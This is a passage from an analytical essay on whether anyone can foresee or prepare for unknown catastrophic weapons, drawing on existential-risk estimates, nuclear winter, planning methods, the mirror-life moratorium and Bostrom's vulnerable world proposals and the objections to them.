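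The ranking of these risks also depends on how bad a catastrophe has to be to count. For near-extinction, the superforecasters agreed with Ord that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For the death of a tenth of humanity, which is closer to Bostrom's threshold, they thought nuclear weapons were a much more likely cause than AI, and natural pathogens (1%) slightly more likely than engineered ones (0.8%).

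New dangers may look large only because our starting guesses are poor and nobody has had time to learn that the dangers are small. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. New technologies have no comparable record. Even if nuclear weapons had a 50% chance of destroying civilisation in any century, it would have had a 57% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945.

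Ord accepts part of this. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his large estimates for uncertain risks could change the most with a little new evidence. But he does not think ignorance is a reason to start from a very low number.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) makes a sharper objection, based on the optimizer's curse. When someone ranks uncertain estimates, the top one is likely to be there partly because of error. Suppose ten threats each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and each estimate is wrong by a random factor of up to 100 in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be about 1 in 200. In titotal's own simulation, the estimate for the top threat was more than 50,000 times too high, though titotal says this factor could itself be wrong by orders of magnitude.

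The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the size of the errors, which nobody knows. Ord did not rank unforeseen risks first, so the curse may apply to them less directly. But he estimated them partly from the known risks, so if he overestimated those, he probably overestimated the unforeseen ones too.

Robert Wiblin suggested to Ord that AI covers computers, pandemics cover the life sciences and nuclear weapons cover physics, which leaves little room for anything else. This is a fair reason to avoid counting the same danger twice. If a future weapon turns out to be an unfamiliar kind of engineered pathogen, Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics may already include it. But a broad category can include a weapon without helping anyone predict it, as "physics" would have included the atomic bomb in 1930.

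If new weapons take decades to arrive, governments may have learned to handle them by then. Ord gives this some weight. He puts the total existential risk over the century at 1 in 6, but at about 1 in 3 if people went on mostly ignoring the dangers. Bostrom and van der Merwe are less hopeful, because the superpowers have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament after decades of obvious danger. Governments might get far less time to deal with a new weapon.

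### Nuclear winter

An unforeseen danger can come from a weapon that already exists. Armed forces had owned atomic bombs for almost forty years before anyone described nuclear winter. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires started by a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated how the smoke might affect the climate. Soot from burning cities could rise above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Harvests would then fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

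Scientists could have asked about smoke much earlier, since Hiroshima had burned. A 1975 US National Academy of Sciences report on the worldwide effects of nuclear war covered dust and damage to the ozone layer but left out smoke. Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter. A general might therefore have believed that his country could strike first and escape the worst, even though smoke from the enemy's cities would have starved his own people.

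Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. A group at Los Alamos calculated in 2018 that a regional war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. If that estimate is even roughly right, most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would come from an effect that nobody had described when governments built the weapons.

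This is good evidence that people can have a weapon for decades without understanding what it would do. It is weaker evidence that people underestimate new dangers in general. Many had feared since the 1950s that a nuclear war could end humanity, chiefly through radioactive fallout, and they may have been roughly right about the scale of the danger while mistaking its cause.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could set off a fusion reaction in the air or the sea and burn the whole planet. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Bostrom points out that the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb later badly miscalculated, and he thinks it lucky that the error came then rather than in the earlier calculations.

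### A toy calculation

The toy calculation below turns the history of new weapons into a probability. It is useful mainly for finding out which assumption matters most, not as a forecast.

In the past 120 years or so, either one or two new classes of weapon have appeared that can kill people in very large numbers. Nuclear weapons are one, and poison gas could be the other. Suppose such classes arrive at random and at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one more within 50 years is then:

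one class in 120 years: 1 − e^(−50/120) ≈ 34%

two classes in 120 years: 1 − e^(−100/120) ≈ 57%

The true uncertainty is wider than this. A single event in 120 years is statistically compatible with an average rate of anything from one every 25 years to one every 2,300 years. The chance of an event within 50 years would be about 86% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower. The rate could also fall if few classes of weapon remain to be found, or rise if AI speeds up research.

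Most new classes would presumably not be black balls, so the next step is to multiply by the chance that a new class is one. Nobody knows that chance, and the table shows how the result changes with it.

| Chance that a new class is a black ball | Chance that the next new class arrives within 50 years and is a black ball |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6% to 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% to 0.006% |

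The probability less than doubles if we count two past classes instead of one, but it falls by a factor of more than 1,600 from the top row to the bottom row. We would therefore learn very little about the danger of a black ball from even a much better estimate of how often new classes appear.

### Why a clean record proves little

The obvious way to estimate the second number is from the record, which contains no black balls so far. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. If a person starts with no idea what share of the balls are black and then draws *n* balls, none of them black, the chance that the next is black is 1/(*n* + 2).

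The probability depends on what we count as a draw. If the draws are chemical explosives, poison gas, germ weapons and nuclear weapons, *n* is 4 and the chance is 1 in 6, as in the top row of the table. If every invention is a draw, *n* is about 1,550, the number of technologies on the historical technology tree, and the chance is about 1 in 1,550. But anyone who counts every invention must also expect hundreds or thousands more draws in the next 50 years, so the chance over that whole period is much higher than the chance on a single draw.

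Both versions treat inventions as interchangeable, but a thousand harmless kitchen appliances are no evidence about the next engineered virus.

Bostrom says that no human civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, but even this claim depends on definitions. He mentions in a note that the people of Easter Island may have brought about their own decline by cutting down their forests, though many archaeologists dispute that story. If it is true, clearing the forests counts as a black ball only if it was a technology and a small island society is a civilisation.

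A deeper problem is that the historical record cannot include the worst outcome, because nobody would have survived to record it. If the inhabitants of a thousand planets all made the same dangerous discovery, and it killed everyone on 900 of them, historians on the other hundred would all find that no invention had ever destroyed their world, and some would conclude that inventions are safe. As Ord put it to Wiblin and colleagues, an existential catastrophe is "necessarily unprecedented" for anyone in a position to study it.

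Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines the evidence. Some argue that our survival is still a reason to think our world is one of the safer ones. The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If a weapon had killed 15% of humanity, the other 85% would know about it. So the absence of such a disaster is ordinary evidence, though it covers only the short period in which anyone could have caused one.

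Survivors can also study near misses. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites a study of such incidents that put the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war below 50%, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger had always been very low. Since experts disagree this much about nuclear weapons, whose history they can study, they are unlikely to agree on the risk from a weapon that does not exist.

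### How hard would the bomb be to make?

Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines a bomb made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. It fairly describes how little anyone knew in 1933, when Szilard thought of the chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain one. If that element had been an ordinary metal such as beryllium, which he considered, a small workshop might have been able to make a bomb.

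Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". Ćirković replies that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. He has a point, since the properties of uranium are not a matter of chance, and physicists can now explain why nobody can make a nuclear weapon from glass and a battery. But nobody could have explained this in 1933. We were lucky in the sense that people looked for a chain reaction without knowing what they would find, and what they found was hard to turn into a weapon.

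In Bostrom's story, Szilard sees the danger but can do little about it. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes every physics department, the expelled students will wonder why, and some will guess correctly. After a few cities have been destroyed, the authorities try to confiscate the world's glass and batteries.

To estimate the second number in the toy calculation, a forecaster would have to know both how hard the weapon is to make and how far the harm from one use would spread. Bostrom also imagines a milder case, in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably survive that. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed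 within a few years.

Neither can be worked out for a weapon without a known mechanism. Physicists began to get an answer for the atomic bomb only in 1940, when Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass.

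## How can anyone prepare for a weapon that cannot be named?

A government in 1930 could not have prepared specifically for the atomic bomb, but it could have stored food, kept spare hospital beds and practised evacuating cities, all of which would have helped after an atomic attack. Preparations for unknown weapons differ mainly in how much a planner has to foresee. Storing grain requires almost no foresight, but to ban a weapon, someone has to be able to describe it.

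### Preparations that need no forecast

The shelters, emergency hospitals and evacuation schemes that British planners prepared before 1939 saved lives, although the bombing was very different from what they expected. General preparations can help against unforeseen weapons because weapons do harm in a limited number of ways. A food reserve would help after a nuclear winter, a crop disease or a submarine blockade of the kind Conan Doyle imagined. Bostrom favours mainly protective work, such as watching for disease outbreaks, strengthening public health services and improving air filters, all of which would help against a pathogen that nobody has yet described.

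Even general preparations depend on a guess about the kind and size of the harm. British officials had prepared for mass burials but not for mass homelessness. World grain stocks usually cover about four months of consumption, which is plenty for a bad harvest but far too little for several years without sunlight.

### Listing what might fail

Assumption-Based Planning requires slightly more foresight. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described the method, which RAND had developed for the US Army. Planners start from the plans they already have and ask what would have to stay true for those plans to work. The method has five steps:

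1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Identify which of them are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to stop an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be welcome.
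5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

During the Cold War, for example, the army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. A Soviet conquest, a European request to leave, or the disappearance of the Soviet threat could have ended that presence. The threat did disappear, but Dewar and colleagues note that this would not have seemed the most plausible of the three, so they advise planners not to rule out possibilities too early.

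In an exercise to find out what might change, 16 experts from RAND and the army imagined waking after a thirty-year sleep. They would have to guess the army's new role, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One question was whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. Asking this is a sensible way to raise the possibility of a new class of weapon without naming one.

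The same approach could have helped in the 1930s. British air-raid planners assumed that an enemy would need many bombers to wreck a city, and anyone could have asked what would happen if one bomber were enough. But the second step counts only plausible events, and a planner who consulted Rutherford in 1933 would have heard that atomic power was "moonshine". Assumption-Based Planning doesn't require planners to know how a weapon would work, but it still relies on experts to judge what is plausible.

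Echevarria considers the method much better than planning for a single most likely future, but he doubts that planners will recognise the signposts. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and genuine, and Echevarria finds none like that in the wars before 1914. Armies assumed that enough firepower might get troops across the deadly zone. When an attack failed in South Africa or Manchuria, observers could blame terrain, training or leadership. The assumption still looked sound several weeks into the First World War.

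Civilian technology was no easier to predict. Around 1900 the petrol engine seemed the least promising way to power a car, partly because it made people "sit over an explosion". Some of the evidence was also false. For example, the arms dealer Basil Zaharoff used lies, bribery and sabotage to wreck European trials of the Maxim machine gun.

Echevarria adds that organisations are bad at seeing their own assumptions, and that shaping and hedging compete for the same money. Before 1914, better guns were a shaping action, meant to keep the assumption about firepower true. Spending on them left little money to hedge against that assumption failing by developing new ways to move through a deep defence.

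Dewar and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that planners will often have to weigh conflicting signs. Where a weapon might first be discovered in battle, as anti-tank missiles were in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, they recommend hedging at once instead of waiting for a signpost. That is good advice, but hedging against every such surprise would be very expensive. They also admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, so they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, though planners could find it useful and still be surprised.

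### Making the discovery first

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch surprised Americans, even though both countries had announced in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites. In February 1958 the United States set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, to prevent technological surprises. The agency pays for risky research in many fields, hoping that American researchers will make important discoveries first. Its managers still have to choose which research to fund, but they can do so without knowing what it will discover.

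This gives the sponsoring country more warning, but it can easily give everyone else less. DARPA paid for early work on stealth aircraft in the 1970s. The first stealth attack aircraft entered service in 1983, but the US Air Force did not publicly acknowledge it until 1988. The Manhattan Project had done the same on a larger scale. Its scientists feared a German bomb, and their secrecy left Japan with no useful warning of an American one.

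The sponsor's advantage may also be brief. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, and Bostrom notes that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Coming first is no advantage if the discovery is a black ball, which destroys its inventors.

The case for such agencies is stronger when they look for defences. In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop its messenger-RNA technology as a fast way to protect people against diseases, including ones nobody had yet identified. Moderna later used that technology for its Covid-19 vaccine. Unlike a secret aircraft, a vaccine method can protect people in countries that had no part in developing it.

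### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses mostly one form of each, such as "right-handed" DNA. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms, and nobody has made one yet. Scientists fear that mirror bacteria could escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

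According to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), scientists first warned in 1992 against trying to create mirror organisms. The warning that attracted wide attention came on 12 December 2024, when 38 biologists and other experts published a commentary in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), together with a 299-page technical report. One of them, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, told The New York Times (2024) that the consequences "could be globally disastrous".

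Kate Adamala, the commentary's first author, had worked towards mirror cells before changing her mind. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports the group's main recommendation that nobody should do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The New York Times called this a ban, while the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* called it a moratorium. "Moratorium" fits slightly better, since the group left open the possibility of changing its mind.

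Agreement on the aim spread quickly. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists discussions at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies.

Scientists found it harder to agree on where the ban should begin. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and may make good drugs, but research on them could also help scientists create mirror life. *Mirror Life* (2025), a science blog post, reports that in September 2025 *Nature* published a news article on this dispute and a commentary by T. Zhu on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop.

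Policy has moved more slowly than discussion. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders as possible first steps toward regulation. In March 2026, as Ireland reports, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could widen the range of people who might try.

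In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot wait for signposts of mirror life, because there are few reliable early warnings and the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. They want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This is the opposite of trying to make the discovery first, and it makes sense if the organism would endanger its makers as much as their enemies. They also recommend working openly with China, because they think secrecy would fail and breed mistrust. In 1939, Szilard tried to keep chain reactions secret from a likely enemy, with mixed results.

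In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, still described the organism as hypothetical and perhaps ten to thirty years away. Matthew Nicotra signed the original warning and helped write both RAND publications, so they are not fully independent support for it. The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is actively pursuing mirror bacteria, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues wrote in July that some laboratories had stated the goal of making a viable mirror cell. Both could be true, since a laboratory can have a goal that it isn't yet working on.

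Mirror life shows that scientists can identify a danger decades before anyone can create it, and that some will give up their own research because of it. But it is an unusually easy case. Researchers could describe the danger because they already understood the underlying biology, whereas nobody in 1930 could have described fission. "I can draw you a list of things that need to happen," Adamala told Scientific American. Those who gave up mirror bacteria have also lost very little so far, because nobody can make them.

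### What Bostrom proposes

Bostrom asks what would protect civilisation from black balls, including those nobody can describe in advance. He considers four possibilities: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance.

He expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, though he does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. Changing motives would have to work on almost everyone. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the answer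 could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of such people then helps only if the answer lies within one particular factor of two, and the chance of that is about 5%:

log₁₀(2) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.05

That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

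Surveillance at home would not stop governments from attacking one another, so he also wants an authority that could stop states from using a black ball. Both would be necessary for a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, because one country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

Bostrom also argues that waiting is risky, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism".

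Bostrom argues that the danger of black balls is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. People often read this as a plea for a world police state, but he explicitly does not decide whether these powers would be desirable once everything else is considered. He would start with smaller steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

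Bostrom thinks that if a technology let almost anyone devastate civilisation, only constant worldwide surveillance would provide a general defence. Ćirković criticises Bostrom's proposals but defends him against Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry on this point, arguing that the powers Bostrom describes grow with the size of the threat.

### Would the remedy be more dangerous?

The most serious objection is that such powers could themselves cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concedes that they could help despots to survive, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He also points out that the bloodiest wars between states relied on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens. Governments also built the most destructive weapons so far, and one of the officers watching the screens might want to use such a weapon.

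Ćirković thinks surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to catch, because oppression makes some of its victims hate humanity. These new would-be destroyers would then seem to justify still more surveillance. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how common it is. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited its scientists in a democracy, so oppressive government is not the only source of would-be destroyers.

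Bostrom replies that careful design might limit abuse, for example by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could see a recording. He adds that a system built calmly might be safer than one a frightened government built after losing a city. He thinks even a greater risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the system prevented something worse.

Whether such a system would be worth accepting depends on the chance of a black ball, which nobody knows. The toy calculation for new classes of weapon gave a chance of between 0.003% and 9% within fifty years. If the chance is 9%, a system that removed the whole danger would be worth having as long as it carried less than a 9% risk of an equally bad tyranny. If the chance is 0.003%, the risk of tyranny would have to be below 0.003%, and it is hard to believe that any system of this kind could be so safe.

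Another objection is that slowing science also delays defences. If Britain had responded to Baldwin's speech of 1932 by halting research in electronics as well as aviation, it would have had no radar in 1940. Differential technological development is meant to avoid this, but it requires people to know which research will turn out to be protective, and the radio engineers whose work made radar possible had not set out to defend cities.

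Speeding everything up would not solve the problem either, because a defence has to be in place wherever an attack might come, and the attacker may need to use a weapon only once. Britain took about five years to turn radar into a working air defence, but nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack in more than eighty years.

Ćirković also objects that the urn makes invention look like a series of blind draws, which is why he proposed a map of technologies. Bostrom had already suggested picturing a crowd of prospectors reaching into the urn for "gold and glory, and citations", which makes invention look more purposeful but no easier to stop. Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology arrives eventually, people can still influence the order, and that delaying a dangerous one by a few years could let a defence arrive first.

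Mirror life fits Ćirković's picture better than the simple urn, because biologists recognised the danger before anyone had created it. But preventing its creation requires every capable laboratory to hold back for as long as the danger lasts.
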